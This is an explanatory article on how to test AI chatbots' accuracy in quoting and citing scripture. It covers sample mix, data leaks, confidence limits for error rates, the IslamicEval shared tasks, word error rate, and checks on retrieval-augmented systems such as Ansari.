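The mix of passages can change the error rate more than the choice of model. Suppose a chatbot misquotes 0.5% of famous verses and 10% of rare ones. If nine out of ten questions concern famous verses, its overall error rate is 1.45%. With equal numbers of each, it is 5.25%. The first figure may be closer to what most users experience, but a preacher who wants a rare verse, such as one from Obadiah, would face the 10% error rate.

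A tester can estimate how famous a verse is by counting how often a distinctive phrase from it occurs in a large collection of web pages. The tester can then choose common, less common and rare passages in fixed proportions. It is also useful to include verses next to famous ones. Jeremiah 29:11 is popular on greeting cards, but far fewer people quote 29:10, so a model that has learned only the popular verse may do badly on the one before it.

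Automatic selection can skew a test's mix of passages without the tester noticing. For its questions on verse texts and surah names, IslamicMMLU uses only verses that closely resemble another verse. Two verses qualify if the distinct words they share make up more than 40% of all the distinct words in the pair. This supplies convincing wrong options but excludes the verses with the most distinctive wording, so scores on these questions don't represent performance on the Qur'an as a whole.

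### Questions that models have already seen

A model can fairly be tested on quoting the Qur'an even if it learned the text from its training data, but the training data should not contain the test questions along with their answers. Forum questions carry a high risk because the replies are often on the same public page. Old exams are risky for the same reason.

Abdelaal and colleagues could not tell whether the models had trained on the source texts for their questions. They argue that memorisation is unlikely to explain the results, partly because scores on the Qur'an varied so much between models. This is weak evidence, because some models memorise much more than others. Their better argument is that they generated the *fiqh* questions from an encyclopedia, so the exact wording of those questions is unlikely to be in the training data.

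The surest protection against leaks is to write new questions and keep them private, but testing a commercial model over the internet still sends them to its developer. A tester can hold back some questions for a final test, or compare scores on old questions and new ones of similar difficulty. A much lower score on the new questions suggests that the old ones leaked.

Developers can also fit a product to a test without training on it. Ansari's developers switched to a different underlying model partly because of results on IslamicLegalBench, a test of Islamic legal reasoning. This was a sensible use of the benchmark, but Ansari's score on it after the switch is not fully independent evidence, because the benchmark influenced the choice of model.

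### How many answers to check

During Ramadan, people rated Ansari's answers to 34 questions and found no fabrications. If each answer independently has probability *p* of containing a fabrication, the chance of 34 clean answers is (1 − *p*)^34. An assistant that fabricated something in 2% of its answers would therefore pass such a test about half the time.

The Clopper–Pearson limit is the error rate at which a result this good or better would have only a 5% chance of occurring. With no errors, the tester solves (1 − *p*)^34 = 0.05, which gives *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/34), or about 8.4%. If there are *x* errors in *n* answers, the limit is the *p* for which the probability of *x* or fewer errors is 5%:

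Σ (from *i* = 0 to *x*) C(*n*, *i*) *p*^*i* (1 − *p*)^(*n* − *i*) = 0.05

Here C(*n*, *i*) is the number of ways to choose *i* answers out of *n*. Over many tests, a limit calculated this way will be at or above the true error rate at least 95% of the time. Ansari's true rate may be far below 8.4%, but 34 answers are too few to show it. The 8.4% limit is one-sided; some reports instead give a two-sided 95% interval, whose upper end here would be 10.3%.

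| Answers checked | Upper limit with no errors | Upper limit with one error |
|---|---|---|
| 34 | 8.4% | 13.2% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 4.7% |
| 300 | 0.99% | 1.6% |
| 1,000 | 0.30% | 0.47% |

To show an error rate below 1%, a tester needs 299 answers with no errors, or 473 with one error. When there are no errors, three divided by the number of answers closely approximates the upper limit on the error rate. Each group the tester wants to make a claim about needs this many answers, so showing a rate below 1% in each of four languages takes about 1,200 answers with no errors.

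Only answers that could contain the error should count. Ansari gave references in 82% of the 34 answers, or about 28. If the other six quoted nothing, they could not have contained a fabricated quotation, and the limit for answers with references is about 10%. All these limits also assume that the questions are a random sample of those the claim covers, and 34 questions from Ramadan may not represent the rest of the year.

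Abdelaal and colleagues measured uncertainty by bootstrapping: they drew many new samples from the results, with repeats allowed, and saw how much the score varied. This works well for a score of 60%. But if the original sample has no errors, every new sample will have none either, so the method wrongly suggests that the error rate is exactly zero.

The Clopper–Pearson limit also applies to answer keys. A professor at Al-Azhar University in Cairo reviewed 213 of IslamicMMLU's *fiqh* questions and rejected three for factual errors. If the 213 are treated as a random sample, the upper limit on the rate of such errors is 3.6%. Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3 Pro differ by only 1.2 percentage points on *fiqh*, so a few dozen faulty questions could change which one scores higher.

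### Several quotations in one answer

Checking three quotations in each of 100 answers tends to give less information than checking 300 independent quotations, because quotations in the same answer tend to be right or wrong together. If the search finds nothing useful, for example, the model may write all three verses from memory. Statisticians measure this tendency with a correlation ρ, which is 0 if the quotations are independent and 1 if those in the same answer are always all right or all wrong. With *m* quotations per answer, the effective sample size is roughly the total number of quotations divided by 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ.

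With three quotations per answer and ρ = 0.5, the divisor is 2, so the 300 quotations carry about as much information as 150 independent ones. If all are correct, the upper limit on the error rate is about 2.0% instead of 0.99%. At ρ = 1 they carry only as much information as 100, and the limit is 3.0%. A tester rarely knows ρ in advance and can't estimate it from a sample without errors. The simplest solution is to count answers instead, and to fail an answer if any of its quotations is wrong.

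Asking the same question repeatedly causes a similar problem. Three hundred answers to ten questions show how consistently the chatbot handles those ten, but they reveal little about how it handles the rest of the scripture.

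## Checking quotations and attributions

Once a chatbot has answered the test questions, the tester has to pick out its quotations and decide which ones are right. This takes five steps:

1. Find every stretch of text that the answer presents as scripture.
2. Look for the nearest passage in the reference text.
3. Label the quotation correct, altered or fabricated.
4. Check the attribution.
5. Record the correct text.

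Experts can do all of this by hand, but a test with thousands of quotations needs software for at least part of it. The first task of IslamicEval 2025 measured how well such software works. Mubarak and colleagues put 251 questions to six language models and asked for evidence from the Qur'an and hadith. Experts in Islamic studies marked every quotation in the answers, labelled it correct or incorrect, and supplied the right text where they could. The organisers count 1,506 annotated answers, although one model left five questions unanswered. Five teams then wrote programs to find, validate or correct quotations, and the organisers scored each job on 104 answers.

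### Finding the quotations

A workable rule is to check any wording the answer attributes to the scripture (or, for hadith, to the Prophet) and to leave out open paraphrase, such as "Paul tells the Philippians not to worry". Quotation marks are a poor guide, because chatbots also put them around ordinary phrases and sometimes leave them off scripture. The rule has to cover misquotations too, so IslamicEval's experts marked "intended" verses and hadiths, meaning text the model presented as scripture, accurate or not.

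A program may find a quotation but get its boundaries slightly wrong, so the competition used character-level F1. Precision is the share of the characters marked by the program that really belong to a quotation. Recall is the share of the quotation's characters that the program marked. F1 combines them:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose a verse takes up 100 characters of an answer, and a program marks 110 characters, 90 of them from the verse. Precision is 90/110, or 81.8%, recall is 90%, and F1 is 85.7%. IslamicEval calculated F1 separately for verses, hadiths and other text, then averaged the three so that the other text, which makes up most of an answer, did not dominate the score.

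The best team, whose method is described in *BurhanAI at IslamicEval 2025 Shared Task* (Al Adel, Soliman and colleagues, 2025), scored 90.06% by asking OpenAI's o4-mini to find text resembling the Qur'an or hadith. Language models count characters badly, so o4-mini wrote short programs to locate the start and end of each quotation. A smaller model that the team trained on 460 examples scored 87.10% and was cheaper and faster.

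Another team, Isnad AI, scored only 66.97% overall and 48.94% on hadiths. A program that marked nothing would have scored 36.17% overall. The team built its training examples by placing genuine verses and hadiths next to stock phrases, such as "God Almighty said" and "Narrated by al-Bukhari". Chatbots introduce scripture in more varied ways, and their misquotations differ from the genuine texts in those examples.

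A program can miss whole quotations and still have a high character-level F1. If an answer contains one verse of 400 characters and another of 40, a program that finds only the long one has an F1 of 95.2% for verses. Testers should also count the quotations the program missed entirely, since nobody will check those.

### Looking for the nearest passage

The program by Al Adel and colleagues searches the reference text in stages and stops when it finds a confident match. It tries:

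- the exact text, then a normalised version
- shared three-character sequences, which survive a few changed letters
- embeddings
- the number of single-character edits that separate the two texts
- shared words and, as a last resort, the overall overlap in three-character sequences

This is fast, because accurate quotations match at the first stage, but stopping early can identify the wrong verse. *Muslim* (2026), which presents an Arabic voice assistant, reports that Elnawasany's verse-matching program got 122 of 124 test cases right. In both failures, one wrong word made the input an exact match for a different verse, as in the chapter 112 example above.

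The assistant asks users to keep reciting when their opening words fit several verses. A tester checking a finished answer cannot ask for more words, but can often use the chatbot's citation. If the quotation differs from the cited passage by only a word or two, that passage is probably the intended source, even if another one matches exactly. If there is no citation, the tester should record all close matches.

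### Correct, altered or fabricated

Exact match is the simplest measure. After normalisation, the quotation is either identical to the passage or wrong. This is a good rule for the label "correct", but it treats a changed conjunction and an invented verse alike. Word error rate (WER) shows how far the wording is from the reference:

WER = (substitutions + deletions + insertions) / words in the reference

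The top line is the smallest number of word changes needed to turn the reference into the quotation. Ben Kaiser's *results with responses* lists what eleven models wrote when he asked for Obadiah 1:16 in the NIV. The verse has 28 words and begins "Just as you drank on my holy hill". The table compares five of the answers with the verse, ignoring capitals and punctuation.

| Model | Difference from the NIV | Word changes | WER |
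|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | None | 0 | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | "have drunk" for "drank" | 2 | 7.1% |
| GPT-4o mini | "For" for "Just"; "have drunk" for "drank"; "swallow, and they will be" for "drink and be" | 6 | 21.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | "The people of the city of Tahpanhes will be destroyed and laid waste" | 25 | 89.3% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Verse 15, with "For" added at the start | 27 | 96.4% |

Only GPT-4o passes the exact-match test. Llama 3.1 70B and GPT-4o mini altered the verse. Llama 3.1 8B fabricated a verse, although the city it mentions, Tahpanhes, is in the Bible. Its word error rate (WER) is below 100% only because words like "the" and "will" happen to match. Llama 3.3 70B has the worst WER in the table, but it quoted verse 15 instead of verse 16, with one added word. Its WER is 3.6% when measured against verse 15. A tester who compared the answer only with verse 16 would mistake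 a wrong verse number for a fabrication.

Some quotations are part real and part invented. Kaiser also gave the models 2 Chronicles 11:13 in the KJV and asked for the next verse. Gemini 1.5 Flash got the first 15 words right, up to the Levites' arrival in Jerusalem, but then invented a reason for their coming, "for their bread was not found". In the KJV, they came because Jeroboam had cast them out of the priesthood. The word error rate (WER) for Gemini's answer is exactly 50%.

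It is reasonable to call a quotation altered rather than fabricated if at least one full clause comes from an identifiable passage, and to have a person decide borderline cases, since no threshold separates the two cleanly. Most fabrications are easier to classify. For example, Israel365 News' *YouVersion CEO* (2026) cites a case in which ChatGPT gave John 5:5 as "We know that we shall behold a Mocker of Defamers". The real verse introduces a man who had been ill for thirty-eight years.

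WER measures how much of the wording changed, which can be a poor guide to how serious the change is. GPT-4o mini kept the general sense of Obadiah at a WER of 21.4%, while the 1631 misprint "Thou shalt commit adultery" reversed the commandment's meaning at a WER of 20%. A person should therefore read the altered quotations and note which ones change the meaning.

Testers also need a rule for partial quotations. IslamicEval counted any incomplete verse or hadith as an error, which makes the check simpler but penalises a common and often harmless practice. Accepting every unbroken extract would be too lenient, because "There is no God" is an exact extract from Psalm 14:1, where the fool says it in his heart. Even a whole verse can mislead when quoted alone. Qur'an 107:4 reads "So woe to those who pray", and only the next verse explains that it means those who are heedless of their prayer.

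In IslamicEval's validation task, systems labelled each quotation correct or incorrect. The winning team, TCE, scored 89.82%, while a program that labelled every quotation correct would have scored 70%. TCE retrieved similar passages and had a language model compare them with the quotation, word for word for verses and more leniently for hadiths. The published percentages are consistent with a test of 570 quotations, of which TCE mislabelled 58 and the runner-up 65.

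*Jais 2*, a later paper, reports that its largest model scored 81.38% on the multiple-choice version of this task. If that version kept the same mix of quotations, a model that judged only by style could reach the 70% baseline by calling every quotation correct.

A checker that is right 90% of the time is not accurate enough to measure a low error rate by itself. Suppose a chatbot gets 20 of 1,000 quotations wrong, and the checker labels 90% of the wrong ones and 90% of the right ones correctly. It flags 18 wrong quotations and 98 right ones, so the chatbot's error rate appears to be 11.6% when it is really 2%. The checker still saves work, because a person can review the 116 flagged quotations instead of all 1,000. Checking a random sample of the other 884 would help estimate how many errors the checker missed.

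### Checking the attribution

An accurate quotation can come with the wrong reference. *Can LLMs Write Faithfully?* (2025) records an answer that cited "There is no compulsion in religion" as Qur'an 2:62, when the line is from 2:256. A program that checked only 2:62 would find nothing similar and might report a fabrication. A tester who searches for the wording can find the real source and record a wrong attribution instead. Another answer in the same log attributes a phrase to 29:46 that is not in that verse. A tester would have to search the rest of the Qur'an before calling that phrase fabricated.

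*AI and Authenticity in Islamic Research* (2026) found that chatbots commonly mentioned hadiths without giving the book, chapter or number. They also used phrases such as "The Prophet said" and credited opinions to unnamed scholars. They rarely gave references that looked authentic but could not be traced. A chatbot that never cites anything makes no wrong attributions, so a test should report both the share of quotations that have a reference and the share of those references that are right.

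A hadith's chain of narrators is also evidence of which collection it came from. Abdelaal and colleagues removed the chains from questions that asked which collection a hadith came from, because the narrators' names could have revealed the answer. If a chatbot quotes a hadith correctly but gives it a chain that does not appear in the cited collection, it has probably mixed up two sources.

### Recording the correct text

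Recording the correct text next to each error lets the developer see what went wrong and other testers check the label. IslamicEval's experts copied the complete verse or hadith from a designated website. If they could not find a valid correction, they wrote "Wrong".

Programs did much worse at this than at finding or validating quotations. A team at the Saudi company HUMAIN got the best score, 68.18%. *HUMAIN at IslamicEval 2025 Shared Task 1* (Omayrah, Alkhereyf and colleagues, 2025) describes a program that looks for an exact match, then for the passage that shares the longest sequence with the quotation, and finally ranks candidates by meaning.

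The experts had found no valid correction for about two-thirds of the errors, so a program that wrote "Wrong" every time would have scored 67.52%. The published percentages fit a test of 308 errors, of which that program would have got 208 right. HUMAIN's program got 210, Al Adel and colleagues' search program got 205, and GPT-5, which they gave the texts and a search tool, got 188.

HUMAIN's program may have corrected more than two quotations. About 100 of the errors had a correction, and a program that restored 60 of those and wrote "Wrong" for 150 of the other 208 would also score 210. The single score is the same for this program as for one that restores two quotations and writes "Wrong" for everything else. In a product, however, the first would replace 58 unrecognisable quotations with real passages that the chatbot may never have meant to quote. It is better to report two figures,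 the share of altered quotations that the program restores and the share of fabricated ones that it leaves uncorrected.

Mubarak and colleagues conclude that developers should try to prevent wrong quotations while the model is writing, for example with RAG, rather than correct them afterwards.

### Errors per quotation and errors per answer

The experts' annotations also show how often each of the six models misquoted. ALLaM-7B, a Saudi model, quoted 84.06% of its 1,104 verses and 59.33% of its 654 hadiths correctly. That leaves 176 wrong verses and 266 wrong hadiths in 251 answers, or about 1.8 wrong quotations per answer. Jais-13B, from Abu Dhabi, quoted 41.72% of its verses and 26.51% of its hadiths correctly. But it quoted only 151 verses and 83 hadiths, so it made about 0.6 errors per answer.

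The table combines verses and hadiths for all six models. The last column uses the average length of each model's answers.

| Model | Quotations | Correct | Wrong per answer | Wrong per 1,000 words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B with RAG | 2,101 | 77.8% | 1.89 | 2.6 |
| ALLaM-7B | 1,758 | 74.9% | 1.76 | 5.9 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 920 | 54.3% | 1.67 | 10.9 |
| Jais-13B | 234 | 36.3% | 0.59 | 12.9 |
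| Qwen3-8B | 434 | 6.2% | 1.62 | 8.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1,361 | 3.0% | 5.26 | 22.9 |

Gemma with RAG ranks first by share of correct quotations but fifth by errors per answer. Jais ranks fourth by share of correct quotations, first by errors per answer and fifth by errors per 1,000 words. Llama is the only model whose rank is the same on all three measures, and it ranks last.

The two Gemma rows compare a model fine-tuned by its developers with and without RAG. With RAG, the share of verses that were correct rose from 65.33% to 82.01%, and the share of hadiths that were correct rose from 38.17% to 63.17%. But the number of verses tripled, from 548 to 1,634, so the average answer contained 1.20 wrong verses instead of 0.76. Wrong hadiths fell from 0.92 to 0.70 per answer. For verses and hadiths combined, wrong quotations rose from 1.67 to 1.89 per answer, while correct ones rose from 2.0 to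 6.6.

With RAG, someone who picks one quotation from an answer for a sermon is much less likely to pick a wrong one, but someone who forwards the whole answer passes on slightly more errors. The developer could probably get most of the benefit by limiting the number of quotations, since at the same accuracy an answer with four would contain about 0.9 wrong ones on average.

A chatbot that avoids quoting can also score well on errors per answer. The prompt asked for evidence from the Qur'an and hadith, but Jais supplied only about one correct quotation for every three answers. Declining to quote when in doubt can be good behaviour, but it should be tested separately. A fair report would give the number of quotations, the share that are correct, and the share of answers with at least one error. That last share cannot be calculated from averages, because ALLaM's 442 errors could be spread over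 most of its answers or concentrated in a few.

These error rates are probably somewhat too high for ordinary purposes, because they count incomplete quotations as wrong. Only one expert annotated each answer, so some labels may be mistaken. The experts also did not judge whether a quotation was relevant to the question. The models were small and released between 2023 and 2025, so their error rates are weak evidence about the large commercial models most people use now.

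### Newer models and IslamicEval 2026

Alghifari, Kartiwi and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating LLM hallucinations in Quranic content*, asked a range of models to produce verses of the Qur'an and scored the answers by exact match. Most of the small open models got fewer than 1% right, and the best commercial model got 69%. When the researchers let small models look verses up in a database, accuracy rose above 95%. The remaining errors probably came from models looking up the wrong verse or changing the text when copying it.

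Recent models sometimes change the wording of text they copy, at least when they aren't told to keep it exact. *Automated IEP Generation from Traditional Chinese Parent-Teacher Interviews via Corpus-Grounded Feature Diffusion* (2026) reports a test in which models extracted parents' concerns from interview transcripts in the parents' own words. GPT-5.4's quotations matched the transcript exactly 46.9% of the time, or 59.4% ignoring punctuation. DeepSeek-V3.2, which is not generally the stronger model, reached 95.0%. The test used only ten interviews and the prompt did not demand exact wording, so these rates can't be applied to scripture, but they are a good reason to check the wording of a RAG chatbot's quotations even when it has retrieved the right verse.

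Alghifari and colleagues presented their work at a conference in November 2025, so the leading models of late 2026 are all newer than their test. Those models may well quote the Qur'an more accurately, but testers should measure this.

IslamicEval 2026 takes citations apart more finely. Magdy (2026), in *Call for Participation*, lists four subtasks:

- finding each fragment of a citation and labelling it as a verse, a hadith text, a chain of narrators or a claimed source
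- judging whether each fragment is correct
- restoring the text of wrong verses and hadiths
- deciding whether the citation is relevant to the question

With these labels, a genuine hadith with an invented chain would count as one correct fragment and one incorrect one.

Teams had to submit their systems to IslamicEval by 1 August 2026. Its page describes the tasks but gives no scores. Entrants may use only models with at most 13 billion parameters, which probably excludes the commercial models behind the best 2025 scores for finding and validating quotations. The results will therefore show how well a small, cheap checker works, which is useful for developers who want to run one on every answer.

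Another limitation of IslamicEval 2025 is that its practice and test answers came from the same six models, so a program could adapt to patterns specific to those models. *Halluscoring 2026* (2026) describes a related competition that tests programs on answers from models absent from their practice data. Anyone planning to use a checker on a new chatbot should likewise test it on that chatbot's quotations, by labelling a sample by hand and comparing the checker's results with those labels.

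### Tests and claims about the Bible

Kaiser's test, which supplied the Obadiah examples, is an early public record of how well models recall the Bible. Best of AI's *Can LLMs Accurately Recall the Bible* (2024) dates it to 29 December 2024 and notes that he set the temperature to 0 so that the models would favour the most probable token at each step. Of his six prompts, two asked for verses in the NIV (Obadiah 1:16 and John 3:16) and three asked for text in the KJV (the verse after 2 Chronicles 11:13, six verses of Lamentations and all of Romans 6). The sixth described a verse and asked only for its reference.

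All eleven models identified the reference, and ten quoted John 3:16 correctly, but only three quoted the verse from Obadiah correctly. Only those three (Llama 3.1 405B, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet) passed all six prompts. Ten models reproduced the whole of Romans 6, far longer than the Obadiah verse. This suggests that how often a passage occurs in the training text mattered more than its length.

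Five quotations per model are too few to establish an error rate. A model that misquoted 15% of passages would still get all five right about 44% of the time.

Bobby Gruenewald, the founder of YouVersion, says in Christian Today's *AI still too inaccurate when it comes to Scripture, says YouVersion founder* that the best model misquotes scripture at least 15% of the time, and that some models do so as much as 60% of the time. The 15% figure is for the Bible versions that are most popular and most widely indexed online, so it is close to the best case.

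YouVersion does not appear to have published the test behind these numbers. The article does not name the models or say how many verses they had to quote, whether the prompts specified a translation, or whether the models could search the web. Some of the errors may be differences in punctuation, so the best model's 15% error rate could mean that it often changes words or that it changes almost nothing but punctuation. YouVersion works with Bible translations and may have tested the models carefully, but outsiders cannot use the figures to compare chatbots or check whether newer ones have improved.

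Larry Sanger, by contrast, calls the models' quotations "stunningly accurate" in *How to set up your LLM as a Bible study tutor*. The worst mistakes he noticed were wrong punctuation at the ends of verses and, once, a missing clause. He did not run a test, and readers easily overlook small changes in wording. Still, his account and Gruenewald's may be compatible if most of the errors are in punctuation.

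Gruenewald repeated his warning in Christianity Today's *YouVersion’s Biggest Problem Is Claude, ChatGPT Misquoting the Bible* (November 2026). He thinks that without safeguards, chatbots could undo the work of Bible translators for a generation. A German summary of the interview, *Verfälscht ChatGPT die Bibel?* (2026), gives no error rates but reports that YouVersion is working with developers and AI companies on benchmarks for the accuracy of Bible quotations. Such a benchmark could settle what the 15% means only if its verse list, prompts and punctuation rule were published, along with separate counts of changed words and changed commas.

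YouVersion avoids the problem in its own app. It has not released an open-ended chatbot, and its AI search answers requests, such as for comfort in grief, with verses taken directly from the Bible text.

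## Testing whether answers rest on the retrieved sources

A chatbot with a search tool can still quote from memory if the search returns nothing useful or the model ignores the results. A verse it learned in training may be correct and pass a check of the wording, but the chatbot might invent the text of a rarer verse. Testers of a RAG system should therefore find out where its answers come from. This is much easier with the system's logs, which record each search and the passages it returned.

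### Where a RAG system can fail

Suppose a user asks what share of an estate the Qur'an gives to an only daughter. The answer is half, from verse 4:11. The system can get this wrong in four ways. The corpus (the set of documents it searches) may not contain the verse. The search may return other verses on inheritance instead. The model may misread 4:11 and answer "two-thirds", the share for several daughters. Or it may answer correctly but cite 4:12, which covers husbands and wives.

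If each of the four parts worked 95% of the time, independently of the others, all four would work for only about 81% of questions (0.95⁴). A tester who measured only the final answers would find the 81% success rate but wouldn't know which part to repair.

Some systems can also fail by misclassifying the question. *Fanar-Sadiq* (Abbas, Ouzzani and colleagues, 2026) describes an Arabic and English assistant that sorts each question into one of nine types before answering. Requests for a particular verse go to a tool that copies the text from a database, while questions about inheritance shares or zakat (obligatory almsgiving) go to calculators. The assistant sorted 90.1% of 700 hand-labelled questions correctly. If it sends a verse request to the wrong tool, the model may write the verse from memory even though the database works.

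### Testing the corpus and the search

A tester can check the corpus by looking up each passage that the answer key depends on. The corpus may differ considerably from what users expect. In *Investigating Retrieval-Augmented Generation in Quranic Studies*, Khalila, Nasution and colleagues (2025) tested 13 open models with a corpus drawn from a book about the surahs rather than the Qur'an itself. A chatbot using this corpus could explain why surah 57 is called "Iron", but it would have to quote many verses from memory.

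The basic measure of a search is recall, the share of the relevant passages it finds. If specialists list four passages that answer a question, and three of them are among the five that the search passes to the model, recall at five is 75%. The tester should measure recall at the number of passages the model receives, since a verse ranked twentieth doesn't help a model that receives only five.

The second task of IslamicEval 2025 tested search on its own. Mubarak and colleagues divided the Qur'an into 1,266 passages by topic and added 2,254 hadiths from an abridged edition of al-Bukhari. For each question, systems returned a ranked list of up to 20 passages. The main measure was mean average precision (MAP), which also rewards putting relevant passages near the top. For one question with *R* relevant passages, average precision is

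AP = (1/*R*) × Σ (precision at rank *k*, for each rank *k* that holds a relevant passage)

If a question has two relevant passages and the system ranks them first and fourth, its average precision is (1/1 + 2/4)/2, or 0.75. Mean average precision (MAP) is the mean of these values over all questions. The task counted only the first ten results for each question. The best of eight teams scored 0.3351. A system would get about that score if every question had one relevant passage and the system always ranked it third.

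The task probably understates how well the systems searched. Specialists often disagreed about which passages answered a question. Their agreement was 0.28 for the Qur'an and 0.24 for hadith, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. They judged only passages that a search program or a specialist had proposed, so a system got no credit for finding a good passage that nobody had judged. The scores come from just 51 questions. MAP is also stricter than necessary for a RAG chatbot, because a model that reads ten passages can use the one ranked third about as well as the one ranked first.

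IslamicEval allowed for questions with no answer in either the Qur'an or al-Bukhari. A system got full credit for returning nothing and no credit for returning anything. Such questions are useful in any test because an embedding search always has a nearest passage, even if it is irrelevant. To filter out irrelevant passages, some teams set a minimum similarity score, and others used a language model to check whether each passage answered the question. A tester should report results on these questions separately, since a search that never returned anything would get all of them right.

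### Searching by keyword or by meaning

*Ancient Wisdom, Modern Tools* (Mandikal, 2024), an early study of retrieval for religious teaching, shows how much the search method can matter. Mandikal built a chatbot about Advaita Vedanta, a school of Hindu philosophy. Its corpus was transcripts of more than 750 hours of talks by one teacher, Swami Sarvapriyananda. Mandikal chose recorded talks so that the model would not already have seen the source.

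Embeddings often failed to separate similar Sanskrit terms, so Mandikal added a search for the question's keywords. The combined score weighted similarity of meaning at 0.2 and keywords at 0.8. The program also lengthened or trimmed the passages to run from the first keyword to the last. Experts rated the results for 25 questions on a scale of 1 to 5, which Mandikal rescaled to 0 to 1. The relevance of the retrieved passages rose from 0.59 to 0.82, and the correctness of the answers from 0.61 to 0.86.

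Correctness improved most on the questions where relevance improved most. On questions about stories the teacher had told, relevance rose from 0.41 to 0.88 and correctness from 0.40 to 0.89. On questions that compared ideas, both started near 0.8 and rose only slightly. This suggests that the search was the weak part, although 25 questions is a small sample and the change in passage length may explain some of the gain.

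Searching by embeddings sometimes works better than searching by keywords. *From RAG to Agentic RAG for Faithful Islamic Question Answering* reports a small check in which embedding search scored 0.138 on Qur'anic passages from the IslamicEval task, against 0.094 for BM25, a standard keyword method. Keyword search works well for a question that mentions *riba* by name, but a question about "charging interest" shares no words with a verse on *riba*, so it is best to test both kinds of question.

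### Removing or swapping the passage

A model can have the correct passage in its prompt and still answer from memory. The simplest test is to remove the passage and ask again. If the chatbot still gives verse 4:11 word for word after the tester deletes it from the corpus, the verse came from memory or from another document that quotes it. The tester should remove every copy, including quotations in commentaries. A chatbot that is supposed to answer only from its sources should then say that it found nothing.

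Answers vary from run to run, so the tester also needs to know how often they change when the corpus stays the same. Suppose the substance of the answer changes for 8 of 100 questions when the tester asks again, and for 60 when the tester removes the relevant passages. The other 40 answers evidently don't need the passages. But the model may still have used them the first time, even if it had also memorized the verses.

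Swapping the passage is a stronger test because the prompt then differs from what the model has memorized. A tester could change "half" to "a third" in Quran 4:11 and see which figure the chatbot gives. Many believers would object to a falsified verse, even in a private test, and a copy could leak. The tester can instead use real text, for example by replacing some NIV verses in the corpus with a less familiar translation and seeing whether the quotations change to match.

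To test answers about religious rulings, the tester can give the chatbot a passage from one school of law, then swap it for a passage from another. Shafi'i jurists generally hold that touching one's wife breaks the state of purity required for prayer, while Hanafi jurists generally hold that touch alone does not. If a question about purity doesn't name a school and the chatbot gives the same answer with either passage, that answer probably reflects the model's training.

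A model that follows its passages closely will also repeat their errors, so the accuracy of the corpus matters more when a model does well on this test. A model can also misuse a passage. Mandikal found cases where the model built a false and irrelevant answer around a single word or phrase in a retrieved passage. Such an answer would pass this test because removing the passage would change it, so testers also have to read the answers as well as count the changes.

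Khalila and colleagues had people rate, from 1 to 5, how faithful each answer was to the retrieved text. Llama 3.2 3B, one of the smallest models, had the highest average at 4.619, compared with 4.571 for Llama 3 70B. The published averages are consistent with 21 ratings per model, and if so, the two models' total scores differ by one point. Llama 3.2 1B averaged only 1.381, a gap that is harder to attribute to chance.

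The study did not score the parts of the system separately. At least seven of the 13 models have exactly the same average for faithfulness as for relevance to the question, so the raters may not have distinguished the two. Scores for the relevance of the retrieved context range from 0.254 to 0.583 across models, but if all the models received passages from the same search, a measure of the search alone would have given them the same score.

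### Checking the citations

Besides checking that each link opens, software should compare the quotation with the text on the page, because a page can load and still show the wrong verse. It should also check the log to see whether the search returned that source. A correct citation that is absent from the log came from the model's memory or from earlier in the conversation.

A person usually has to judge whether the source supports the sentence. *From RAG to Agentic RAG for Faithful Islamic Question Answering* gives an example in which a model says that the time for Fajr, the dawn prayer, begins at true dawn, and cites Qur'an 2:187. The grader marked the answer correct because it matched the answer key. But 2:187 is about fasting: it tells believers to eat and drink until the white thread of dawn is distinct from the black, and doesn't mention the prayer. The verse supports the description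 of dawn, but the rule about the prayer needs another source.

A grader can catch this by reading only the sentence and the cited passage and marking the support as full, partial or absent. The test should report both the share of citations that support their sentences and the share of religious claims that have a supporting citation. If it reported only the first figure, a chatbot could score 100% by making ten claims and citing a supporting source for only the safest one.

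### How Ansari searches

Kadous, Elsayed and colleagues (2026), in *Ansari*, describe their assistant in enough detail for a tester to see where each check would fit. It answers a question in four steps:

1. The software sends the conversation to a language model (Gemini 3.5 Flash when the paper was written) with descriptions of four search tools. These cover the Qur'an, hadith collections, an encyclopedia of Islamic law of about 18,000 pages, and an encyclopedia of *tafsir* (commentary on the Qur'an).
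2. The model either answers or requests a search.
3. The software runs the search and returns passages with the details needed to cite them, such as a verse number or a hadith's collection, number and grade.
4. The model reads the passages and may search again. It can make at most ten tool calls per question, with no more than three in a row to the same tool, and must then answer from what it has found.

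Ansari's system prompt (the standing instructions that the model receives with every conversation) tells the model to cite a hadith only if a search returned it, and not to attribute a statement to a scholar without a specific reference. Kadous and colleagues call the corpus "the boundary of assertion", but models sometimes fail to follow instructions. Software could enforce the hadith rule by comparing each hadith in the answer with the search results and blocking any that didn't match. The paper doesn't describe such a check, or any test in which the developers removed or swapped passages.

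A tester with access to the logs could measure how often the model breaks the rule. Any hadith that appears in an answer but not in the search results counts as a violation, even if it is genuine. Obscure questions are the most informative, because the model may use up its ten calls without finding anything and still have to answer.

About 65% of Ansari's answers cite primary sources. The main concern is that some of the others may make religious claims from the model's memory, but there could also be harmless explanations. Some are presumably replies to greetings or feedback, and some may rest on the encyclopedia of law, which isn't a primary source. If the figure covers every conversation since the launch, it also includes more than a year of answers from before Ansari had any retrieval.

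The developers' figures on tool use don't show whether the uncited answers rest on retrieved sources. In a sample of 22,081 conversations, the model searched the Qur'an in 51.6%, hadith in 43.8%, the encyclopedia of law in 34.1% and the commentary in 3.2%. Many conversations used several tools, so the share with no search could be anywhere from zero to 48.4%. To find out, someone would have to randomly sample the uncited answers, pick out those that make religious claims, and check each against the logs.

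### What IslamicFaithQA found

*From RAG to Agentic RAG for Faithful Islamic Question Answering* introduces IslamicFaithQA, a set of 3,810 questions that shows how much retrieval changes the final answers. The researchers took questions from existing tests, keeping only the hardest where difficulty was rated, and had GPT-4.1 rewrite them as short questions with a single answer. GPT-4.1 also graded the answers as correct, incorrect or not attempted, and agreed with human graders on 79% of a sample of 200.

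In standard RAG, the system searched once and gave the model the five verses closest to the question. In agentic RAG, the model could search by meaning, search within a surah, look up facts about a surah and read a particular verse. Extra training on Islamic questions, without retrieval, raised Qwen3-4B from 21.85% correct to 30.83%. Adding standard RAG to the trained model raised it to 38.85%, a gain of about 8 percentage points, and using agentic RAG instead raised it to 48.90%.

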